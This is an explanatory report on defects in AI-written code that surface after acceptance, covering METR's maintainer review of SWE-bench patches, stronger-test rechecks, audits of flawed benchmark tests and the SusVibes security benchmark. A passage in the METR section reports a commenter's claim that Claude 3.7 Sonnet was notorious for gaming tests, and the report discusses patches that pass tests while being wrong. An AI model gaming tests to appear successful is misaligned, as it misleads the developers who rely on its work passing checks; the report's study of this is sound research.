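# Latent defects in AI-generated code that surface after acceptance

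## How AI-written code is checked, and what can be found only later

A latent defect is a fault that is already in the code when a team accepts it but that people notice only later. Code is accepted when it passes whatever check decides its use, which may be a test suite, a reviewer's approval, or a merge into the project's main copy. Programmers have always shipped latent defects, but these defects matter more now because language models write a large part of new code. The models often work as coding agents, which read a codebase, edit its files and run commands over many steps with varying amounts of human supervision.

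*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) cites the companies' own figures for AI-written code: Google attributes 75% of its new code to generative AI, and Microsoft attributes close to 30% of its whole codebase. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Google's covers only new code. What happens to code after acceptance affects cost as well as safety. An older analysis cited in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) attributes around 70% of the total cost of software to maintenance.

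Researchers disagree about whether AI-written code has more latent defects than human-written code, and about whether the usual way of training coding models contributes to these defects. Both disputes depend on what each check can detect, which is easiest to see in a short example.

### One function, from prompt to merge

Suppose a company runs a web application for invoices, and a developer asks a coding agent to add an endpoint that returns an invoice by its number. (An endpoint is an address on a web server to which other programs send requests.) The agent writes this:

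```
def get_invoice(number, caller):
    require_login(caller)
    invoice = find_invoice(number)
    if invoice is None:
        return not_found()
    invoice.due = invoice.sent_on + days(30)
    return invoice
```

The function checks that the caller has logged in, looks up the invoice, adds a due date and returns the record. It never checks that the invoice belongs to the caller, so any customer with a login can read any other customer's invoice by changing the number in the request. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (Kaur, 2026) uses much the same example to illustrate the flaw in its title. MITRE's *CWE-862*, the entry for missing authorization in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives a similar example of a bulletin board where the login works but any member can open private messages meant for someone else.

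When the agent writes the code, it has the prompt and whatever files it has opened. The prompt doesn't specify who may read which invoice. MITRE lists this weakness partly as an omission in design, and notes that it can arise when a team turns a single-user application into one for many users. A human programmer given the same one-sentence request could make the same mistake, but probably wouldn't after sitting through a meeting about customer privacy.

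Automated tests come next. Each runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Suppose there are three: the owner of invoice 1041 logs in and gets the right record, a request for a nonexistent invoice gets a "not found", and a request without a login is refused. All three pass, and none could have caught the missing ownership check, because none involves a second customer. *AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026) makes the same point about security scanners: to demonstrate the flaw, a tester needs at least two accounts and has to fetch one account's records while logged in as the other. That test takes only a few lines to write, but someone has to think of it, and anyone who did would probably have written the check too.

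Many projects also run static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. MITRE rates these tools as of limited use for detecting missing authorization, because many applications have custom permission schemes and some functions are intentionally open to everyone. When a tool finds no permission check, it often can't tell whether the omission was deliberate. More generally, the survey *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that static analysis tools address only about 16% of the issues that manual reviews identify.

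Then the agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers can review, merge or refuse. A reviewer mostly reads the diff, the list of added and removed lines. The diff contains no ownership check, but this alone is weak evidence of a defect. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) notes that the check often sits outside the function that handles the request, for instance in middleware, which runs before that function. To recognize the defect, the reviewer would have to know that no such layer covers invoices. Even if a check exists, it may not meet the paper's definition. On every path through the code, the check must apply to the logged-in caller and the specific object requested, end the request if it fails, and be strong enough for the operation (permission to read an invoice shouldn't let anyone delete it).

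The research on what reviewers catch, much of it older than coding agents, is not very encouraging on this point:

- *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a manual classification of over 1,400 changes that reviews prompted in two open-source projects. Three quarters concerned maintainability, such as naming and readability, and one quarter concerned what the code did.
- About 1% of review comments address security, according to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review*.
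- *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites studies in which 64.7% of pull requests drew no comments and 18% got a bare "looks good to me".

These numbers need careful interpretation, because a silent approval can follow a careful reading and most changes may raise no security question. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further, citing a Microsoft study to claim that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. It is a position paper against human review, and the finding supports its argument, but the same study also reports that review spreads knowledge and improves maintainability.

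Merging adds little further checking. A project may rerun its full test suite, which can expose a clash with another module that the diff didn't show. The invoice function has no such clash, so the maintainer merges it, and the missing check becomes a latent defect.

### When the faults come to light

Customers who use the endpoint ask for their own invoices and get them, so it appears to work. Barach explains that even an attacker's request has a valid login and a well-formed address, so a firewall that looks for suspicious patterns has nothing to flag. The fault surfaces when somebody, perhaps a curious customer, a thief or a security researcher, tries another invoice number. Kaur collected 84 confirmed cases of this kind from HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report flaws to companies. The companies' own checks had presumably not found these flaws first. Her sample covers only organisations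 that run such programmes and publish the reports, and it can't show how many flaws remain undiscovered.

In Barach's main example, from 2025, two researchers got into McHire, a recruitment chatbot platform, with "123456" as both user name and password. They could then retrieve other people's chat transcripts and contact details by counting down through applicant numbers. Around 64 million records were potentially exposed, though the vendor disputes the scale and says the researchers viewed only a handful. Barach does not link the faulty code to an AI model.

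A missing ownership check is a *security weakness*, a property of the code that an attacker could exploit even if every honest user gets the right result. Some weaknesses are not exploitable yet. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system command that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote in an unsafe form. The command wasn't necessarily exploitable as written, but it could have let an attacker run commands if untrusted text ever reached it.

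The line that sets the due date has two other faults, which are found in different ways. One is a *bug*, behaviour that differs from what the program should do. The function crashes on draft invoices because they have no sending date. Testing didn't reveal this because the tests happened to use an invoice that the company had already sent. The first customer who opens a draft will get an error message, which could happen on the first afternoon, or months later if drafts are rare. Liu and colleagues describe real cases. In Firecrawl, a popular open-source project, the coding agent Devin passed a variable that it had never defined, and the maintainer fixed the error 42 days later. In Intel's librealsense, a similar error by Copilot lasted over three weeks.

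The other fault is *technical debt*, a design or coding choice that saves effort now but makes later changes harder. The company's billing module already has a setting for the payment term, but the agent wrote 30 days directly into its code. This causes no problems while the two values agree. When the company moves to 14 days, the developer who updates the setting also has to search for the second "30" and change it. If she misses it, the debt becomes a bug and customers see the wrong due date.

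Finally, some code is changed after the merge even though nothing was wrong with it. For example, the company decides six weeks later that an endpoint should return a PDF, so a developer rewrites its last line.

Studies often put several kinds of problem under one label. Liu and colleagues count security issues, correctness errors and code smells (patterns that make code harder to maintain without necessarily making it fail) as technical debt. This is defensible, since each can leave work for later, but code smells make up 89.3% of their total, so the total is much larger than the number of bugs.

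### Why a later change is not yet a defect

Version-control systems record every edit, so researchers can easily measure how soon people rewrite new code. The best-known measure is churn, the share of new lines that somebody changes or deletes soon after they were written. *Will It Survive?* (2026) reports that GitClear, a company that tracks churn in its industry reports, uses a 14-day window.

Churn includes both bug fixes and other changes. Rahman and colleagues treat a later modification as neutral because developers also edit code to add features or adapt it to a new environment. Xia and Miller try to separate these reasons by sorting later changes into corrective maintenance, which repairs faults, and other kinds, including adaptive work such as updating a library, perfective work such as adding features, and preventive work such as tidying. Only corrective changes count against the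 original code, and only if they are sorted correctly, which is difficult. Rahman and colleagues searched for the keyword "auth", short for authorization, but it also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits (recorded sets of edits). This inflated the share of preventive work on agent code until they switched to matching whole words.

The measure can also miss a serious defect. Suppose a developer fixes the worst fault in the invoice function by adding two lines after the lookup to refuse the request if the caller is not the owner. The original lines stay unchanged, so a study that tracks them would count them all as surviving. Code that nobody uses can also survive indefinitely, whatever its quality.

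### Tests as a training signal

Tests are also used to train coding models. A model first learns to predict text, including much code. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, its developers give it programming tasks that come with tests, let it make many attempts, and run the tests on each one. Attempts that pass receive a reward, and training makes similar attempts more likely. This training is outcome-graded, meaning that the reward depends on a result a program can check immediately. Developers may combine it with other signals, such as human ratings. Common benchmarks are built in the same way. Rahman and colleagues note that SWE-bench measures whether an agent can resolve a real issue at the moment it generates the code.

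The *grading window* is the span of time and the set of properties that a grader can observe before it gives its score. For the invoice function, the window is perhaps a few seconds long and contains three behaviours. All three faults lie outside it. The missing ownership check and the crash on drafts could be detected immediately with one more test for each. The harm from the hand-typed "30" depends on a decision that the company hasn't made yet, so no test of present behaviour can measure it. A grader would have to rely on a stand-in, such as a penalty for values that duplicate an existing setting.

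### Hazard ratios and odds ratios

Most studies of merged code report their results as one of two ratios. One is the hazard ratio (HR), which compares the hazards of agent-written and human-written lines after the merge. The hazard is the rate of change among lines that are still untouched. For example, if developers change 15 of 1,000 agent lines and 10 of 1,000 human lines in the first week, the hazards are 1.5% and 1.0%, so the HR for that week is 1.5. The second week's hazards are calculated from the remaining 985 and 990 lines. A statistical model, usually Cox regression, combines the comparisons over the whole period into one HR. An HR of 1 means no difference, and an HR above 1 means that agent lines change sooner.

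The method can include recently merged code because it counts each line for as long as the researchers could observe it. However, a single hazard ratio doesn't show how the difference between the two kinds of code varies over time. *Will It Survive?*, an earlier study by Rahman's group, found a hazard ratio of 0.83 over the whole period, but the two kinds of code changed at about the same rate in the first two weeks.

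An odds ratio (OR) compares two groups on a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a pull request needed a repair within a month. If 30 of 100 agent pull requests and 20 of 100 human ones needed a repair, the odds are 30/70 (0.43) for agents and 20/80 (0.25) for humans, which gives an OR of 1.71. The agent pull requests were 50% more likely to need a repair (30% versus 20%), not 71% more likely. When the outcome is rare, the OR is close to the ratio of the two probabilities.

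Both ratios normally come with a 95% confidence interval. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference at all.

### Why the comparison has to come from the same project

Human programmers leave out ownership checks too. According to Kaur, OWASP, an organisation that ranks web security risks, introduced a name for the attack in 2007, long before language models were writing production code. A count of faults in AI-written code is therefore not enough to establish that the code is worse than what people would have written. Liu and colleagues found 484,366 issues in about 302,600 AI-authored commits and measured how long the issues lasted. They did not run the same analysis on human commits, so their study does not establish whether people would have introduced fewer.

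The human code should also come from the same project. Suppose developers change half of all lines within a year in a busy project and a tenth in a quiet one, whoever wrote them. If agents wrote 900 lines in the busy project and 100 in the quiet one, and humans wrote 100 and 900, pooling the projects would show that developers changed 46% of agent lines and 14% of human lines. Agent code would look more than three times as unstable, although authorship made no difference in either project. This matters in practice because Xia and Miller found that the gap between agent and human code varied widely from one project to the next.

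Comparing human and agent code can mislead even within one project. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 34.1% of human-added lines but under 4% of agent-added lines were in folders for third-party or machine-generated code, which developers tend to replace wholesale. When the researchers included those folders and counted every line equally, the share of human lines that had changed rose from 30.1% to 50.3%. Teams may also give agents different work than they keep for themselves, and comparing code within one project doesn't correct for that.

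The labels that separate AI-written code from human-written code are also imperfect. Rahman's group audited 325 merged pull requests that a public dataset attributed to agents and judged 6.2% to be essentially human work. Xia and Miller warn that commits labeled "human" may contain AI suggestions that left no trace in the record. Such mislabeling tends to make the two groups look more alike than they are, so a finding of no difference is weaker evidence than it appears.

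## Patches that pass the tests but that maintainers would not merge

Tests are usually the first check on new code, so the earliest way to find latent defects is to have people who know the project review code that has just passed its tests. A team relying on the tests alone would have accepted any faults these reviewers find. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of this kind in March 2026.

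METR took its patches (sets of code changes) from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an issue (a bug report or request) that human developers have already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch without seeing the tests. A grading program then runs tests that failed on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved, along with tests that already passed and should still pass. A patch counts as correct if it passes them all.

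Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. By the counts in METR's appendix, 265 of the patches had passed the tests, and the rest seem to be failed patches that METR used for a separate check. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch, though it concedes that AI-written code can be recognizable by its style.

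### The human baseline

METR also mixed in 47 patches that human developers had written for the same issues. The projects had merged all 47, but METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, the maintainers still rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, and METR concludes that the last step to a merge is partly a matter of taste.

To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the issues, the model scores 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests. After the adjustment, the models' test scores are on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7. (The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.) Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points, with a standard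 error of 2.2.

METR says maintainers would refuse roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. In its data, the average model passed the tests on about 57% of the issues, so the raw gap of 34.9 points means that maintainers turned down about 60% of the passing patches. After the adjustment for taste, the share is about 42%.

METR's error bars do not include the uncertainty in the adjustment itself. With only 47 human patches, chance alone could put the true baseline anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would make the gap between 16 and 30 points. The baseline may also be too high, because the human patches are part of the projects' history and a maintainer might recognise one and approve it for that reason. This would make the models look worse than they are. Neither problem seems large enough to remove the gap. METR also tried a looser standard, which counted any passing patch that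 maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to a merge, and the models' scores were again roughly half of their test scores.

Acceptance by maintainers also seems to be improving more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but this result is much weaker. METR's appendix gives both results for several subsets of the data:

| Patches included | Average gap in points (standard error) | How much slower acceptance improves, in points a year (standard error) |
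|---|---|---|
| All five models, normalised | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, raw | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that were state of the art at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

Restricting the data to state-of-the-art models removes only GPT-5 but shrinks the difference in trend to a third of its standard error. In scikit-learn, the difference in trend changes sign. The gap in level is clearly positive in every row. It is more than twice as large in pytest as in scikit-learn, but a single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so it is impossible to tell whether the project is stricter or just that reviewer.

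METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's is about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests, and about 8 minutes if it means maintainers would merge the patch. METR had to extrapolate to get these numbers because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length.

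### Why the maintainers refused

The maintainers chose a main reason for each refusal. "Core functionality" means the patch doesn't resolve the issue or has bugs. "Breaks other code" means it damages something else in the project. "Code quality" covers problems such as verbose code and ignored conventions. In the invoice function from the previous section, the crash on draft invoices would be a core functionality failure, and the hand-typed "30" would be a code quality problem.

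The mix of reasons changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also flagged more core functionality failures among its passing patches.
- Claude Opus 4 won hardly any more merges than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got more patches past the tests, and the maintainers then refused many of them for code quality alone.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on code quality.
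- GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

Only some of these refusals concern faults a user would ever notice. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals to basic functional errors. Some of the code quality refusals concern technical debt, and others only house style. METR's categories don't separate the two, so the 42% is not a rate of latent defects.

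The setting was also artificial. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise a pull request after an objection and try again. METR therefore does not claim that the models cannot write mergeable code, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without continuous integration, the automated service that reruns tests and style checks on every pull request, although METR told them that the patches had passed the tests. METR also deleted leftover debugging files from the patches and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which favoured the models. Because nobody merged any patches, the study does not show what would have happened to the accepted ones later.

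The human solutions in the sample were also small, changing about 17 lines on average. METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller earlier study, used changes that averaged over 500 lines. METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, give or take 19 points. METR staff then reviewed some of these pull requests and found that none could be merged as it stood, because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. This suggests that the gap between passing tests and being mergeable may be wider for large changes. But the sample is tiny, the reviewers were not maintainers and knew that the code was AI-written, and there was no human baseline. A commenter on METR's post also objected that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for gaming tests, and asked for a replication with another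 model. The 2026 study partly addresses this objection, since the gap appears for all five of its models.

The models in the 2026 study are now old, with none later than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder pointed out that the study left out GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were already in use when the results appeared. Joel Becker, a co-author, commented that even a tenfold gap closes fast if AI capabilities double every three to six months. He may be right, but this assumes that maintainers accept a larger share of patches as other measures of capability rise, and METR's trend estimates are too noisy to confirm that.

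### Stronger tests for patches already counted as correct

Better tests would have caught some of the faults that maintainers notice. Several groups have therefore written extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and used them to recheck patches that had passed the original tests.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human developer changed while fixing the issue, and skips the rest of the project's tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of the tests on 877 passing patches from three coding agents, and 68 (7.8%) broke something. A real project would probably have caught these before the merge, because continuous integration normally runs the full suite.

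They then built PatchDiff, a tool that uses a language model to write tests on which the AI patch and the human patch behave differently. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). One of these patches concerned SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Users who had switched off automatic evaluation couldn't create a point in the plane with real coordinates, because SymPy wrongly rejected the coordinates as imaginary. The agent CodeStory patched this by skipping the check whenever automatic evaluation is off. Points with real coordinates now work and the benchmark's tests pass, but SymPy also accepts points with imaginary coordinates. The human developer had corrected the check instead.

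A patch can differ from the human patch and still be correct, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51. In a typical undecided case, Matplotlib, a plotting library, crashed when users tried to save certain figures to disk. The agent's patch fixes the crash but leaves a reloaded figure without its drawing surface, while the human patch keeps the surface available. The issue doesn't specify what should happen after reloading.

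Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the three agents' scores by about 6 points. The estimate applies the 22-in-77 rate to all 260 divergent patches and adds 23 wrong patches that only the full test suite caught. It counts every undecided patch as acceptable. If all of them were wrong, the share would be about 31%, so most of the uncertainty comes from vague issues rather than the testing method.

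*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports far fewer problems. The researchers had GPT-4o write additional tests and checked by hand every case where the AI and human patches gave different results. They found insufficient tests in only 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Agents had produced 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) failed the new tests. The paper's opening example comes from SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks that the researchers also checked. A curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data. The original test removed values from both x and y, and an IBM agent passed it with code that fails when only x has missing values. The researchers also found that the benchmark's software had misread some test logs and recorded failed tests as passed. Correcting both problems raised the number of wrongly accepted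 patches on SWE-bench Verified to 169 and lowered the top agent's score there from 55.0% to 53.6%.

A year later, the same first author published a much more aggressive attempt, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which had GPT-5 write tests for the code around each fix. GPT-5 then produced deliberately wrong patches that still passed the existing tests, and wrote more tests to catch them. The resulting suite rejects 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents, or 19.8%. The top agent's score drops from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. UTBoost's tests reject only 105 of the same patches. This twentyfold difference comes from the tests, so the number of hidden faults a study reports depends heavily on how thorough its tests are.

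The result also depends on what counts as a fault. In one Django task, 25 patches pass a database password to another program without first converting it to text. They passed the original test, which used a text password, but fail the new one, which uses a number. On a real website, this fault would stay hidden until somebody put a purely numeric password, without quotation marks, into the settings file. A maintainer might well want it fixed, but it is much less serious than failing to resolve the issue.

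Tests built around the human solution can also reject other correct solutions. The SWE-ABS team found that its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on peculiarities of the human patch, and it revised or removed them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that this figure counts tasks with bad tests, not the share of good patches that the tests wrongly reject. The SWE-ABS team examined 100 rejected patches by hand and assigned every one a type of error (47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes), but it doesn't report how many, if any, a maintainer would have considered fine. The claim that one in five "solved" patches is wrong is therefore better read as an upper estimate for the faults that these tests can detect. None of these test suites targets security, which needs its own tests.

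Agents often write tests while they work, but the benefit is limited. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which the agent could see AI-written tests but not the benchmark's own tests, which were hidden. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 first attempts passed the visible tests, but 50 of those failed the hidden ones. After the agent revised its code in response to the visible tests, 251 patches passed them, but 64 of those failed the hidden ones. The revisions therefore increased the number of patches that passed both sets of tests by 8 and the number that passed only the visible tests by 14. With GPT-4o the increases were 9 and 13.

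All of these studies use the human patch as the standard of correctness, so they can't show how often human patches would fail equally rigorous tests. The problem predates coding agents. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of automatic repair programs in which only 11 of 84 patches that passed their tests were correct. Wu and colleagues cite another study, which found that patches by novice programmers overfitted to their tests in the same way.

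### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes the opposite error, in which correct patches fail the tests. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

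The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepts only one particular implementation. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. This name does not appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behavior that was not requested in the issue. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but the human developer had fixed three in the same pull request, and the tests cover all three.

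The 59.4% is a share of the tasks OpenAI audited, though The Decoder reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, which is still more than the 5–10% estimated by Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark. OpenAI's engineers looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed, so their audit was better suited to finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient. UTBoost and the study by Wang and colleagues began with patches that had passed, so they could find only tests that are too lenient. The results don't contradict each other, because a single test suite can easily have both faults.

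OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation, having estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Many had overly strict tests, but in 9.4% of the tasks, the human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little and let incomplete fixes pass. Applying the SWE-ABS method to 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks also lowered agents' scores by 16.5 points on average, about as much as on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that the harder benchmark's tests are no better.

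The strict tests matter for METR's study because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would refuse. A pylint patch with the "wrong" function name breaks this assumption if a maintainer would have merged it. To check the assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and they found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. Correcting for this rate hardly changed the results, but the sample was small and not random.

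OpenAI's 59.4% and METR's one in 27 measure different things. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests could reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers judged whether the tests had actually done so. METR's figure can be much lower because a patch that fails an unfair test may be wrong anyway, or may work but be too untidy to merge.

If 59.4% of all the failed patches in METR's study were correct, and maintainers would have accepted them as often as the passing ones, the normalised gap would fall from 24 points to about 10. The real correction must be much smaller than this deliberately harsh estimate, because OpenAI had picked out the tasks most likely to have unfair tests, and METR's older models also failed many ordinary tasks.

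The assumption affects only the comparison of overall scores, not the share of passing patches that maintainers refused. That share is the relevant figure for latent defects, because a team that relies on tests wouldn't accept a failing patch.

OpenAI's audit also gives a reason to suspect that METR's result is too favourable to the models. All the models that OpenAI probed could reproduce some of the benchmark's human patches or task descriptions from memory, in some cases word for word. OpenAI tested newer models than METR did, but METR's models may have seen the same public code in training. If so, some of the patches that maintainers accepted were partly recalled from code their projects had already merged, and maintainers would reject a larger share of the patches the same models write for new issues.

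## Working code that fails security tests

None of the extra tests in the previous section targeted security. To find security weaknesses, researchers run two sets of tests on the same code. Functional tests check that the code does its job, and security tests check that a particular attack on it fails.

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021) found security weaknesses in about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for the study, but it didn't test whether the programs worked. Newer benchmarks test both security and functionality. The most informative is SusVibes, from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025). In vibe coding, people describe what they want and accept an agent's code with little or no review.

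### How the benchmarks build their tasks

SusVibes builds its tasks from real mistakes by human programmers. It collected about 20,000 records of open-source projects fixing a vulnerability, and kept those in Python where the developers had changed the tests along with the code. For each one, it took the version just before the fix. A language model then deleted the whole feature that contained the vulnerability and wrote a request to build it, phrased like an ordinary issue with no mention of security. The agent gets the project without the feature and has to write it again.

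Each project already had the functional tests before the fix, and its developers added the security tests with the fix. The researchers ran both sets on three versions of each project. The version with the feature missing had to fail, the old human version had to pass the functional tests but fail the security tests, and the fixed version had to pass everything. Five software engineers then checked whether the security tests would also accept secure solutions that differed from the human fix, and rewrote any tests that might not. That left 186 tasks from 100 projects. The reference solutions change 175 lines on average, about ten times as many as the human patches in METR's study.

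*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) has models build small web applications from a specification. It combines 28 scenarios with 14 web frameworks, for 392 tasks, and tests the finished applications with exploits that security experts wrote. The best model of early 2025 produced code that was both correct and secure on 35% of the tasks. SusVibes is closer to most professional work because the agent has to fit its code into a large existing project.

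### A login that answers too quickly

The main example in the SusVibes paper is a function in Django, a framework for building websites. A well-designed website doesn't store passwords directly. It stores a hash, a scrambled version from which it is hard to recover the password. Computing a hash is slow on purpose, so that attackers can't try many guesses. The agent had to write the function that checks a typed password against the stored hash. In simplified form, SWE-agent (an open-source coding agent) running on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote this:

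```
def verify_password(password, stored_hash):
    if password is None or not is_usable(stored_hash):
        return False
    return hasher_for(stored_hash).verify(password, stored_hash)
```

Some accounts have no usable password, for instance because their owners log in through another service. For these accounts, the function returns `False` without computing a hash. `False` is correct because no password should open such an account, and the functional tests pass because they compare return values.

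The flaw is in the timing. The site takes about as long to reject a username that doesn't exist as it does to reject a wrong password for a real account. With the agent's function, it replies measurably faster if the account exists but has no usable password. An attacker can send a list of names to the login page, time the replies and learn that some of those people have accounts, which is useful for phishing. The secure version avoids this by doing a fake check that takes about as long as a real one. A reviewer who didn't know the reason for the fake check might delete it as a waste of time.

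This is a fairly mild flaw. It exposes only accounts without a usable password and doesn't let anyone log in. Other cases in the paper are more serious:

- In Buildbot, a tool that automates software builds, the agent's code sends users on to another page without removing line breaks from the address. An attacker can use the line breaks to plant a cookie in the user's browser, and in some setups take over the user's account.
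- In Wagtail, a system for editing websites, the agent's code copies a link into a page without checking that it is a web address. Someone with an editor's account could store a link that runs a script in an administrator's browser.
- In aiohttp-session, a library that keeps users logged in, the agent's code stores the time when a session began and the maximum age it may reach, but never compares them. A stolen login cookie therefore works indefinitely.

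### How many working solutions were secure

Zhao and colleagues tested 12 combinations of agent and model on 186 tasks, and none produced working, secure code on more than 12.9% of them. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced the most working solutions, 106 (57.0% of tasks), but only 22 of these (11.8% of tasks) were also secure, which means 79% of its working solutions were insecure.

Larger changes were harder to secure. When the reference solution changed a single file, 66.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions with SWE-agent worked, and 15.4% both worked and were secure. When it changed more than two files, the rates were 30.3% and 3.0%. Only 33 tasks were in this second group, so 3.0% is a single solution, but the other models also did worse on them.

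The paper concludes that people who accept code after it passes functional tests will leave vulnerabilities in the project around 80% of the time. That figure applies only to tasks like those in SusVibes, which all involve features where at least one programmer has already introduced a vulnerability. Most features in a typical project are less dangerous. The security tests also check only for the flaw that the project's developers fixed, so a solution that passes them may contain others.

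Overly strict tests probably explain little of the gap. In the paper's first version, which used 200 tasks and predated the engineers' revisions, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 61% of tasks and code that was both working and secure for 10.5%. The scores after the revisions are only slightly different.

### What security hints gained and cost

These agents had already received a general reminder to follow good security practice. The researchers then tried two stronger instructions with SWE-agent and Claude Sonnet 4. In one, the agent had to look through a list of weakness types and pick the relevant ones before writing any code. In the other, the researchers told it which type of weakness the task involved. The paper gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts out of 186:

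| Instruction | Working | Working and secure | Working but vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 106 | 22 | 84 |
| Agent picks likely weaknesses first | 93 | 27 | 66 |
| Researchers name the weakness | 103 | 28 | 75 |

Both instructions reduced the number of vulnerable solutions that passed functional tests. When the agent picked the weaknesses itself, this number fell by 18, but the agent also produced 13 fewer working features. When the instruction named the weakness, the agent produced only three fewer working features. The paper suggests that hints may make the agent more careful about the risk but also distract it from ordinary requirements.

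The two hints increased secure solutions by only about 3 points each, which could be due to chance. In *Agent Security League*, Compagna (2026) ran one setup ten times on 20 of the tasks, and the security score had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points across runs. The first version of the SusVibes paper also found no overall gain. The loss of 13 working features is less likely to be due to chance.

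Even when the agent knew the type of weakness, 75 of its 103 working solutions contained the flaw. This suggests that forgetting about security is only part of the problem. An agent given a hint such as "timing discrepancy" still has to work out from the rest of the project where in Django the timing matters. Agents that had to find the weakness themselves picked about seven types per task, though most tasks involved just one, and still often missed the right one.

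### Whether newer models do better

Endor Labs, which sells code security tools, has run the benchmark on many models newer than those in the SusVibes paper. It uses the original 200 tasks but leaves 21 out of its scores because their security tests are too strict. For example, a test for Jinja, a library for web page templates, requires the error message "Spaces are not allowed", so an agent that blocked the malicious input with a different message failed. Because of these exclusions, Endor's scores are not directly comparable with the paper's.

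The table below combines scores from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with newer ones from Haynes's *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (2026). The last column is the number of working but vulnerable solutions the scores imply for the 179 tasks.

| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions | Working but vulnerable (count) |
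|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% | 85 |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% | 132 |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% | 109 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% | 85 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% | 74 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% | 86 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% | 89 |

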